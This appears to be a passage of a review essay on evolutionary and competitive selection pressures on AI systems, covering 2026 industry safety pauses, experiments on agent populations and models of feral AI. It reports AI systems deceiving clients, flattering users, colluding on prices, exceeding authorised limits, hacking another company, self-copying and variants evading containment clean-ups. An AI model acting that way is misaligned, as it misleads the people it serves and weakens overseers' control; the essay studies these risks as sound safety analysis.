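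Cowen also found Hendrycks's evidence about incentives weak. It includes stories about a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and about Delhi residents who bred cobras to collect a bounty. Cowen thinks the cobra story is probably false. A better example from the same paper is an AI agent that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by circling through the same three targets, without ever finishing the course.

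Researchers have since built some of what Cowen wanted. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can direct support to helpful systems, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* replaces random biological mutation with AI systems that design their own descendants. But even a very simple model shows what the disagreement about markets depends on.

Suppose that skipping a safety check adds b to an AI product's logarithmic growth rate per generation, as long as nobody notices. In each generation there is a probability q of a scandal, after which the product keeps only a fraction f of its users. The long-run growth advantage of skipping the check is then

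s = b + q ln f.

Because f is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and a scandal reduces s. Let b be 0.05, or roughly 5% more copies per generation. If a scandal drives away half the product's users, skipping the check is an advantage in the long run unless q is above about 7%. If a scandal drives away 99% of them, the threshold is only about 1.1%.

Airlines resemble the case with the large loss. Crashes are public, investigators usually find the cause, and the victims are mostly customers. An AI agent's mistakes may be hard to trace and may hurt people who never chose to use it. Hendrycks's pessimism is reasonable where q is tiny or f is close to 1, and Boudry and Friederich's optimism is reasonable where customers or courts punish failures severely.

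Harsher punishment also makes hiding misbehaviour more advantageous to a product, though, because hiding it makes a scandal less likely. Better detection doesn't have this drawback if the product can't evade it. Hendrycks's agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" does best where penalties are severe and inspectors are easy to fool.

### Danger without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao (2026) take a third position, stated in the title of their *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Some of Boudry and Friederich's examples support a claim of this kind. An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. Humans would fully control which systems reproduced, and the systems would be dangerous because they had the traits people wanted. Such systems would not need human-level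 intelligence to be dangerous. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI able to evolve could pose risks long before reaching that level.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen explains why he doesn't expect language models to try to dominate people. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them shortcuts for avoiding danger. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. A language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their requests, so it has no comparable history of struggling to stay alive. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own to survive or compete.

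Heylighen's claim that AI systems have no drive to survive is fairly persuasive for a model that answers a question and stops. It is less persuasive for an agent with a long task, which has a reason to keep running until it finishes, wherever its goal came from. Even if Heylighen is right, selection for usefulness can still go wrong, because people can reward only what looks useful to them.

Flattery is an everyday example. Hendrycks warns that when people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, a model with more knowledge than they have could get more reward by giving the answers they expect. An executive who consults a flattering model before a merger could lose a lot of money, although the model would have no stake in the outcome.

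### What AI companies did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies sometimes held back models they could have profitably released, so competition did not always override caution.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Hendrycks would predict, since the company kept the option of being cautious mainly for when caution would not make it lose its position.

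The events of the summer fit his account less well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

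In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after further incidents, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

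The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding an unwanted trait in it, which is a good example of domesticated evolution. It did so despite intense competition, which counts against the view that developers will release whatever sells.

This is still a fairly easy case for caution, because customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI had just been through a public scandal. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that put other people at risk. Withholding one model also doesn't remove the trait from the lineage. If OpenAI trains the next version until it passes the same tests, that version could stay within its limits generally, or mainly when it recognises a test.

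These are a few decisions by two companies, so they can't show how the industry will behave in general. But they suggest that competition influences what companies promise in advance more than how they respond once something has visibly gone wrong. If so, caution depends on accidents that people notice and can recover from.

### What buyers, developers and regulators reward

Buyers reward AI systems that are cheap, capable and pleasant to use. Their preferences protect them much better than they protect everyone else. Cowen is probably right that few buyers want an assistant that is ruthless towards its owner, but a company may be happy with an agent that misleads a supplier or hides a defect from an inspector, at least until the deception is discovered.

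Developers reward whatever helps them win customers and release the next model on time. They also reward good results in safety tests, which exposes them to the problem known as Goodhart's law. Heylighen illustrates it with schools, where teachers under pressure to raise exam scores teach to the exam, and the scores become a worse measure of what pupils understand. Similarly, a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests may learn less and less from the results.

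Regulators can correct some of this by making developers pay for harm to outsiders, as they did with aircraft and reactors. This works best for harm they can measure and trace to a particular company.

Growing dependence on AI is harder to deal with in this way. A company that hands more of its work to AI systems may save money and please its customers. Over several years, its staff may lose the skills to do the work, or even to check it, and the AI systems become too costly to remove. Because no scandal marks this change, q in the formula is close to zero, and even a small saving is enough for the practice to spread.

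## What does competition do to AI agents in experiments?

Researchers have started putting groups of AI agents under competitive pressure and recording what changes. Most of them call the result "evolution", but their experiments involve three different processes. In selection among agents, some variants are eliminated and others are copied, so the population can change even if no individual does. In training by reward, a developer adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more of the behavior that won. In self-revision, an agent reviews its own performance and rewrites its instructions.

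Experiments on selection are the most direct test of the claim that competition will shape AI agents whatever anyone intends. Training by reward depends on a developer's choice of reward, and self-revision depends on an agent that can work out why it lost, but selection requires neither.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed so that selection was almost the only thing that could happen. Each population had twenty agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

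Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer but could write as much as they liked. In the other, they weren't fined for mistakes but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) of output. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The program then replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent also started with 1,000 units.

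At first the agents got about 37% of the problems right and used about 310 tokens per answer. At that level, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, so it was on course to go bankrupt in about five rounds. The table shows the results over 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end (of 20) | Final share of the largest lineage |
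|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral (no money, random removal) | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The evolved prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read them. Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" where mistakes cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens cost money.

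The agents could not have been strategising, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them what the market paid for or that they could go bankrupt. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether an answer was right. Claude had no information about the market when it rewrote the prompts. A silent calculator wrote little because its prompt told it to, and such prompts became common because the agents that had them ran out of money more slowly. Similarly, the travellers who kept going in Alchian's example were the ones on the road with petrol.

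### Was it selection or the rewriting?

When Claude rewrites a prompt for an arithmetic service, it might tend to add advice about care and rigour. After enough rewrites, accuracy would rise even if every prompt were equally likely to be copied. Biologists call this tendency mutation bias, and the neutral condition measures it. That condition had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

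Accuracy rose there as well, from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out some bias. Taken at face value, the rise means that rewriting alone, rather than selection, could account for 29 of the 57 percentage points in the rise to 94%. The true figure is probably lower, because the market that fined mistakes replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so had far fewer rewrites. Its final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but its final token use was not.

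The collapse to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because the market that charged for tokens replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as the neutral condition. Accuracy in that market also moved opposite to the way rewriting seemed to push it.

### Correlated traits

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell even though nothing rewarded wrong answers. It fell because a language model multiplies long numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy correlated with average token use at r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection did not create it.

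Biologists call traits correlated when they tend to change together because they share a cause. Dairy farmers, for example, bred cows for high milk yields and got cows that were also less fertile. In the standard model of this process, the expected change in average accuracy over one generation is

ΔA = G_AA β_A + G_AT β_T.

Here β_A and β_T are the strengths of direct selection on accuracy and on token use. G_AA is the heritable variation in accuracy, and G_AT measures how much inherited differences in accuracy and token use vary together. In the market that charged for tokens, β_A was zero, so the first term was zero. But β_T was negative and G_AT was positive, so accuracy still fell.

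Competition can therefore produce a trait that nobody wanted or rewarded. This complicates the comparison between AI companies and dog breeders, because a breeder who selects for one trait also gets whatever comes with it. The side effects can also be good. In the market with fines for mistakes, some surviving prompts included instructions for agents to think out loud, which would make their work easier to check.

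Pilgrim and colleagues didn't run a market that charged for both tokens and mistakes, but their averages allow a rough guess about one. Compare a silent agent (160 tokens, 10% accuracy) with a careful one (443 tokens, 94% accuracy). The silent agent saves 283 units per answer but makes 84 more mistakes per hundred answers. The careful agent therefore does better if the expected fine per mistake is above

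283 / 0.84 ≈ 337 units.

A fine of 500 would be enough if buyers checked every answer, but if they checked fewer than about two-thirds, the silent agent would have the advantage again. A similar collapse in quality seems most likely in work that buyers often can't check, such as legal advice or a summary of a long report, and less likely in arithmetic, which they can check easily.

Hendrycks would probably count the silent calculators as selfish because they saved money while giving useless answers. But like a program that replaces clerks, they didn't deceive anyone or resist removal.

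### The same rule, different models

Selection can also produce cooperation, depending on the model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of twelve agents, running on older models, play a game about generosity. In each round, the program paired the agents and made one of each pair the donor. The recipient got double whatever the donor gave up. The group does best if everyone gives a lot, but each agent saves resources by giving nothing. Donors could see how much the recipient had given to its last partner, and a little of what that partner had done before, so they could refuse to help agents that had been stingy.

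After twelve rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o populations became slightly less cooperative in all five. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose in some runs, then collapsed.

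Claude's success seemed to depend on how generous its first generation was. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, and in the two failures it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which cooperation never develops, but five runs are too few to establish this.

In another version of the experiment, donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's. Claude populations generally did better with this option. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

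This was selection among agents, but their instructions said that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it. The experiment also had no neutral condition. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so some of the increase may have come from the way Claude writes strategies. All three models are now well out of date. Still, the experiment shows that the outcome depends on the variants the model produces as well as on the selection rule.

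### Selecting with imperfect tests

AI companies choose which models to release and build on partly by testing them. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens if those tests are imperfect. Each simulated "model" is a collection of beliefs rather than a language model. Each belief has one score for how good it looks on a test and another for how much good it does in use. A belief that looks good and does harm counts as deceptive. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

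The quality of the tests is the correlation ρ between the two numbers. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection begins is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

Before selection, the share of beliefs that are deceptive, meaning they look good but do harm, is 25% if the tests are worthless (ρ = 0) and about 10% even if the tests are fairly good (ρ = 0.8). Selection then removes many of the beliefs that look bad, whether or not they do harm. The deceptive share rises to about 35% with worthless tests, since half of the beliefs that look good are harmful, and is zero with perfect tests.

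Eicher's more worrying result comes from a version with three clusters of beliefs: benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Comparing these figures overstates the effect of selection, because the 32% includes any belief that looked good and did harm, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster would have fit that description from the start.

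The simulation also compared ways to reduce deception. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not reduce deception by itself, and made the models slightly less beneficial. Making the tests steadily more accurate reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which Eicher thinks would be economically costly. Doing both and allowing mutation reduced deception and increased the models' true value without lowering their test scores.

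The models in this experiment are simulated, and the main result follows closely from the assumptions. A harmful belief affects a model's chance of reproducing only through the test, so the simulation leaves out the fact that real companies sometimes withdraw a model because it hurt someone. The simulation is most relevant to harms that are hard to notice after release, where a test may be the only chance to catch them.

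### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used reward to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

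Trained models usually beat their untrained versions, by small margins. They also produced more of several kinds of harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o, despite instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the results for the second method, which had larger average gains. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Harmful content | Share of messages before training | Share after training |
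|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
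| | | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

This paper's best-known figures sound more dramatic. Its abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For Llama, disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

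Some of the falsehoods were small and easy to miss. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. One post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the news article reported at least 78. Inventions like these could make a message more vivid, and the simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't catch them. In the earlier formula for when skipping a safety check is worthwhile, the experiment's design therefore set the probability of a scandal to zero.

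El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

It is less clear that winning caused the increase in harmful content. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often after training, yet misrepresentation in them rose by about 40% from its initial level. Perhaps training a model on its own messages makes it less careful, however the messages are chosen. Training a version on randomly chosen messages would help settle this, as the neutral condition did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

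### Agents that rewrite their instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revise themselves. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of what it could do. A client, played by GPT-4o, picked a winner based only on what they said. Another copy of GPT-4o compared their statements with the private descriptions and counted the falsehoods. After one bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

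The experiment covered 50 scenarios and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% before the revision to 20–48% afterwards. The share of an agent's turns that contained a falsehood rose for every model, including from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

Before any revision, though, these agents already told at least one falsehood in between 84% and 94% of sessions, and they still lost nearly every bid. Lying alone therefore can't explain why they later won. They may have become more persuasive in other ways, or learned which lies worked.

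Ying and colleagues also had agents revise their instructions with guidance to be honest. Gemini won every contract after this revision, so an agent steered towards honesty could still win in this market. But the guidance didn't make Gemini honest. By the study's own measure, the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi K2 made more separate false claims per session than the versions revised without guidance, although the claims appeared in fewer turns.

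Strategies built on deception also seemed to transfer better to new situations. When the researchers moved strategies from one scenario to nine others, Qwen won all nine after guidance to deceive and 67% after guidance to be honest. Nine scenarios are a small sample, but a plausible reason is that a dishonest bidder can claim whatever each client asks for, while an honest one has to find real strengths that suit that client.

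The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Testing that would require a population in which successful strategies spread over time, but in this experiment each agent revised its instructions once and left no copies. The experiment does show that an agent able to reflect on a loss can become a more successful liar after a single session, whereas selection would probably take much longer to produce that change.

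Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied a market in which sellers gain by competing less. Two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for rival products and could see each other's past prices, but couldn't talk. The competitive benchmark was the Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own. Prices above this benchmark are a sign of collusion, and the agents set such prices from the start, without extra advice.

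Another language model then studied the records and wrote advice for both agents, revising it three times. By the second revision, the advice was to "ratchet" prices upward when a competitor's prices rose. Total profit didn't change significantly, but prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would have been under a monopoly. The same pattern appeared in four markets that the adviser hadn't seen.

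This is closest to self-revision, except that an outside adviser did the revising. The adviser aimed to raise the two sellers' combined profit, so competition didn't drive the revision either. A similar situation could arise if two real competitors bought pricing software from the same company. The earlier result may matter more, because the agents charged more than the competitive price before anyone had optimised anything. Several AI agents in the same market won't necessarily compete in the way customers need.

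### Survival, mates and simulated worlds

Competition to survive might affect agents differently from competition to reproduce. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid, where they gathered food, traded and fought. They used up food every turn and died if they ran out. In a second version, eight agents could propose reproduction and the other eight could accept or refuse. The agents made 76 attacks in one survival game and none in the game with mate choice.

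This striking difference comes from one game of each kind. The game with mate choice used a smaller grid and lasted 40 turns rather than 60. Agents lost the same amount of food per turn in both games, so the contrast isn't really between harsh and easy conditions. Pasichnyk also reports that agents communicated only in the game with mate choice, but agents in the other game could not send messages.

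The title refers to the psychological idea that people perform best under moderate stress. In the survival games, trade did peak at a medium food cost, with 29 trades versus 8 to 16 at the other levels. Each level had only one game, except the lowest, which had two.

Neither version tests selection. The three offspring born in the game with mate choice inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but not strategies, because the same language model controlled every agent. The experiment shows how a fixed model responds to different circumstances, without any training or revision of the agents' instructions.

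The same caution applies to simulated worlds such as Emergence World 2, where agents may form alliances, steal or cooperate, and some may be eliminated, but, like Alchian's travellers, they don't reproduce.

### From toy markets to real ones

In a population of twenty agents, luck can look like selection. In the neutral condition run by Pilgrim and colleagues, where no prompt had any advantage, the largest lineage still grew from one agent to an average of 32% of the population. By the earlier formula for how fast a variant spreads, that is equivalent to a growth advantage of about 0.09 per round, compared with about 0.23 in the market that charged for tokens. Without the neutral runs, readers could easily have mistaken a good part of the 0.23 for the effect of better prompts. In a market with millions of agents, luck would matter much less and small advantages would matter more.

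The toy markets also put agents under much stronger pressure than most products face. Bankruptcy came within about five rounds, which is why 25 rounds were enough. A company may keep a slightly wasteful AI agent for years because switching is a nuisance. The experiments therefore show which way a population can move under strong pressure, but not how fast a real one would move.

Buyers in these markets were either absent or very easy to fool. Nobody needed the answers in the arithmetic market, so nobody left when 90% were wrong. The client in the bidding experiment never found out whether the winner could do the work. Real customers and courts would punish some of these failures, as they have punished airlines. A good next experiment would give buyers a memory and let them check some fraction of what they bought, to measure how much checking is needed for honest agents to win.

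Finally, the experimenters decided what counted as success and which agents had successors. Pilgrim and colleagues set the fines, Vallinder and Hughes kept the richest half, and Eicher used a formula. These are all cases of domesticated evolution, although the experimenters fixed the selection rule in advance and applied it without examining the agents themselves. The agents couldn't change that rule. A silent calculator had no way to copy its own prompt, talk customers into accepting worse answers or persuade anyone to cancel its debts. More capable agents in a real market might be able to do some of these things, and the traits that spread would then depend partly on how the agents could change the rules.

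## What happens as AI systems need humans less in order to reproduce?

So far, people have decided which AI systems get copied. If AI systems could copy themselves and get their own computing power, people would lose much of that influence, and selection would favour whichever systems spread best. In 2026, biologists and a philosopher argued in the journal PNAS about how close AI is to doing this. Later that year, Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model to work out when competition would favour AI systems that help humans, and how this changes as those systems need humans less.

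### Parasites in a computer's memory

Evolution is feral when systems reproduce without human control over which ones are copied. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) calls this the ecosystem scenario and calls domesticated evolution the breeder scenario. Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists, and Steels, an AI researcher, think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, where they expect cheating, parasitism and deception to evolve even among very simple systems.

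Part of their evidence comes from Tierra, a simulated world built by the ecologist Thomas Ray. Its organisms were short programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Copying errors supplied the variation. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure was for rapid copying. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so programs shrank. Some became parasites, with no working copying instructions, and ran their neighbours' instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that hyper-parasites and defences evolved next, and cooperation later.

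The result doesn't depend on the details of Tierra. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes simulations that started with a hand-designed program that copied other programs with occasional errors. Short parasites appeared almost immediately, and the other programs evolved a way to slow down copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

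Parasitism evolved in these simulations without anyone having to reward it. But the programs could copy one another from the start, and little besides copying affected their success. The simulations are good evidence of what feral evolution can produce, but not of how likely commercial AI is to become feral.

### Does imperfect control breed evasion?

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect containment of an evolving AI will select for AI that evades it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

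Suppose a clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies of a rogue program, but only 90% of the copies of a variant that hides better. The variant's survival rate is ten times as high, so each clean-up multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary copies by ten. Three clean-ups would take the variant from one in a thousand copies to about half.

The population also shrinks, however. If each surviving copy turns into R copies before the next clean-up, which removes a fraction k of them, the variant will die out if

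R(1 − k) < 1.

If each clean-up removes 90% of a variant's copies (k = 0.9), the variant has to multiply more than tenfold between clean-ups to survive. Control can therefore work even if each clean-up misses some copies, but it has to remove the variant that hides best faster than that variant multiplies, and finish before one that hides better appears. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. But software might multiply much faster than smallpox did, so k might have to be very close to 1.

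### Breeders, hackers and parasites

Boudry replied to the paper in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and later condensed his arguments into a commentary for PNAS. He agrees that feral AI would be dangerous and hard to stamp out, but he doesn't think AI is close to becoming feral or that feral AI would end the world.

Part of the disagreement is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread that the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do it, as when medieval dogs and crops came from the separate decisions of thousands of people. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish.

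Boudry is right that decentralised selection isn't the same as feral evolution. But a criminal who breeds a model to deceive pensioners is still in control of it. The criminal is to blame, as Boudry's framework implies, but that doesn't make the pensioners any safer. Having many breeders also makes it more likely that one of them will release a system that copies itself, which Boudry thinks will plausibly happen at some point, by accident or through malice.

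Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents. The system tests each new agent on programming problems and keeps the promising ones for further rewriting. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, so humans still determine which agents have descendants. This seems correct, although nobody has to approve each new agent.

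Boudry expects that if AI did go feral, the result would resemble the contest between malware and antivirus software. A new virus may have an advantage at first, but defenders usually respond long before it reaches every computer. This contest has continued for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, which suggests that defenders can keep up with human hackers. Because most malware depends on people for new tricks, the record is weaker evidence that defenders could keep up with programs that invent their own ways to evade detection.

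Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that a parasite without hosts dies too. An AI system that depended on people for electricity and repairs would be in a similar position, but one that could supply these things itself would not.

### The reply from Müller and colleagues

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that humans breeding AI systems could go wrong too. Evaluators can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of catching the failure.

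In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats his point that dog breeders succeeded without knowing genetics. But a dog with a rare fit of aggression can hurt only the people near it, while every copy of a model may have the same flaw. If a model is used 100 million times a day, a failure that happens once in a million uses would happen about 100 times a day.

Müller and colleagues also worry that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use it to copy themselves. Boudry replies that deception, in the biological sense, has to benefit the deceiver, and that a language model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. If they do, a model's chance of leaving successors depends partly on whether the companies notice its deception.

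Recent models have also copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues say this ability could allow feral evolution to begin, but they don't describe it as a result of evolution.

They conclude that governments should act before the danger is certain, and cite the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people have often used this principle to block technologies whose benefits outweighed their risks, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the practical disagreement is mostly about broader measures. Complete central control over copying, for example, would probably rule out open-weight models, and the case for giving them up depends much more on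 how near the danger is than the case for the ban does.

### Helping humans as insurance

If dependence on humans restrains AI systems, we should be able to work out how much is enough. Lo and Zhao model a population of AI instances, each defined as a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as copies of one model, form a lineage. In every generation, a share f of the lineage's instances are aligned, meaning that they do useful work for humans and give up a fraction c of the resources they would otherwise use for copying. The rest are self-directed and use all their resources for copying.

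Copies of one AI system can also fail together, because they share weights and infrastructure. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. In the model, each generation has a probability p of a shock, such as a faulty update, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, humans restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and at s = 0.5 they restore both kinds at the same rate.

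An instance that humans restore leaves h_H copies. Every instance also leaves h_A copies after a shock without human help, which is its capacity for autonomous restoration. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). If humans provide only restoration, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

G(f) = p ln[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)].

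The first part of the formula is growth during shocks, and the second is growth in normal generations. The formula averages logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that falls to zero once is extinct, however much it grew before.

In one of the paper's examples, a shock comes in 5% of generations and alignment takes up 10% of an instance's resources. Targeting is perfect, m is 2, h_H is 1 and h_A is 0. The table gives the formula's results for lineages with different aligned shares.

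| Aligned share | Copies per instance, normal generation | Copies per instance, shock | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | None: the first shock ends the lineage |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.534 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.565 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.558 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest expected number of copies per generation, at 1.90 per instance compared with 1.76 for the fully aligned lineage, but it has only about an 8% chance of lasting 50 generations. The lineage that does best in the long run is half aligned. Its aligned instances slightly reduce its growth in normal generations but save part of the lineage in a shock. The AI systems don't have to understand this benefit for selection to favor it, because lineages without that protection eventually disappear.

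The differences are small, however. The half-aligned lineage's advantage over the fully aligned one is about 0.017 per generation. By the earlier formula for how quickly an advantage spreads, the half-aligned lineage would take about 550 generations, or roughly 140 to 550 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of a population containing only those two.

### How much accuracy and dependence does it take?

The aligned share that maximises long-run growth is

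f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that self-directed instances get anyway because of poor targeting, and the third subtracts what a lineage can do for itself.

Setting f* to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours zero alignment if humans target too inaccurately, even when AI systems depend on them completely. It also does so if autonomous restoration is too large relative to human restoration, even when targeting is perfect. With a 10% cost of alignment, the formula gives the following limits.

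| Chance of a shock per generation | Highest possible aligned share | Minimum targeting accuracy s, if h_A = 0 | Maximum h_A/h_H, if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

A lineage can pass each test separately and still fail when the two weaknesses combine. In the 5% case, targeting accuracy of 80% and an h_A/h_H of 20% are each within the table's limits, but together they reduce f* to zero.

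In the 5% case with no autonomous restoration, humans have to be about 2.9 times as likely to restore an aligned instance as a self-directed one. When shocks come once in a thousand generations, the ratio is about 101. By making shocks rarer, more reliable AI infrastructure makes this kind of insurance less valuable.

People can also reward AI systems in normal times, for example with money or computing power. Let B be that reward as a fraction of the copies a self-directed instance would otherwise leave. Selection favours full alignment if

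(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% offsets a 10% cost of alignment, no matter how rare shocks are. Insurance is the paper's more original part, but ordinary payment probably matters more today because customers pay for AI systems every day and rarely have to rescue them from disaster.

### How the incentive can disappear

AI lineages might invest in protecting themselves. In the worked example, an aligned instance spends 10% of its resources on humans and in return gets one copy after a shock. If spending the same 10% on backup servers saved more than one copy, selection would favour the servers. In the model, once self-protection saves more copies for the same resources, the aligned share that selection favours drops straight to zero, although the lineage still spends something on protection.

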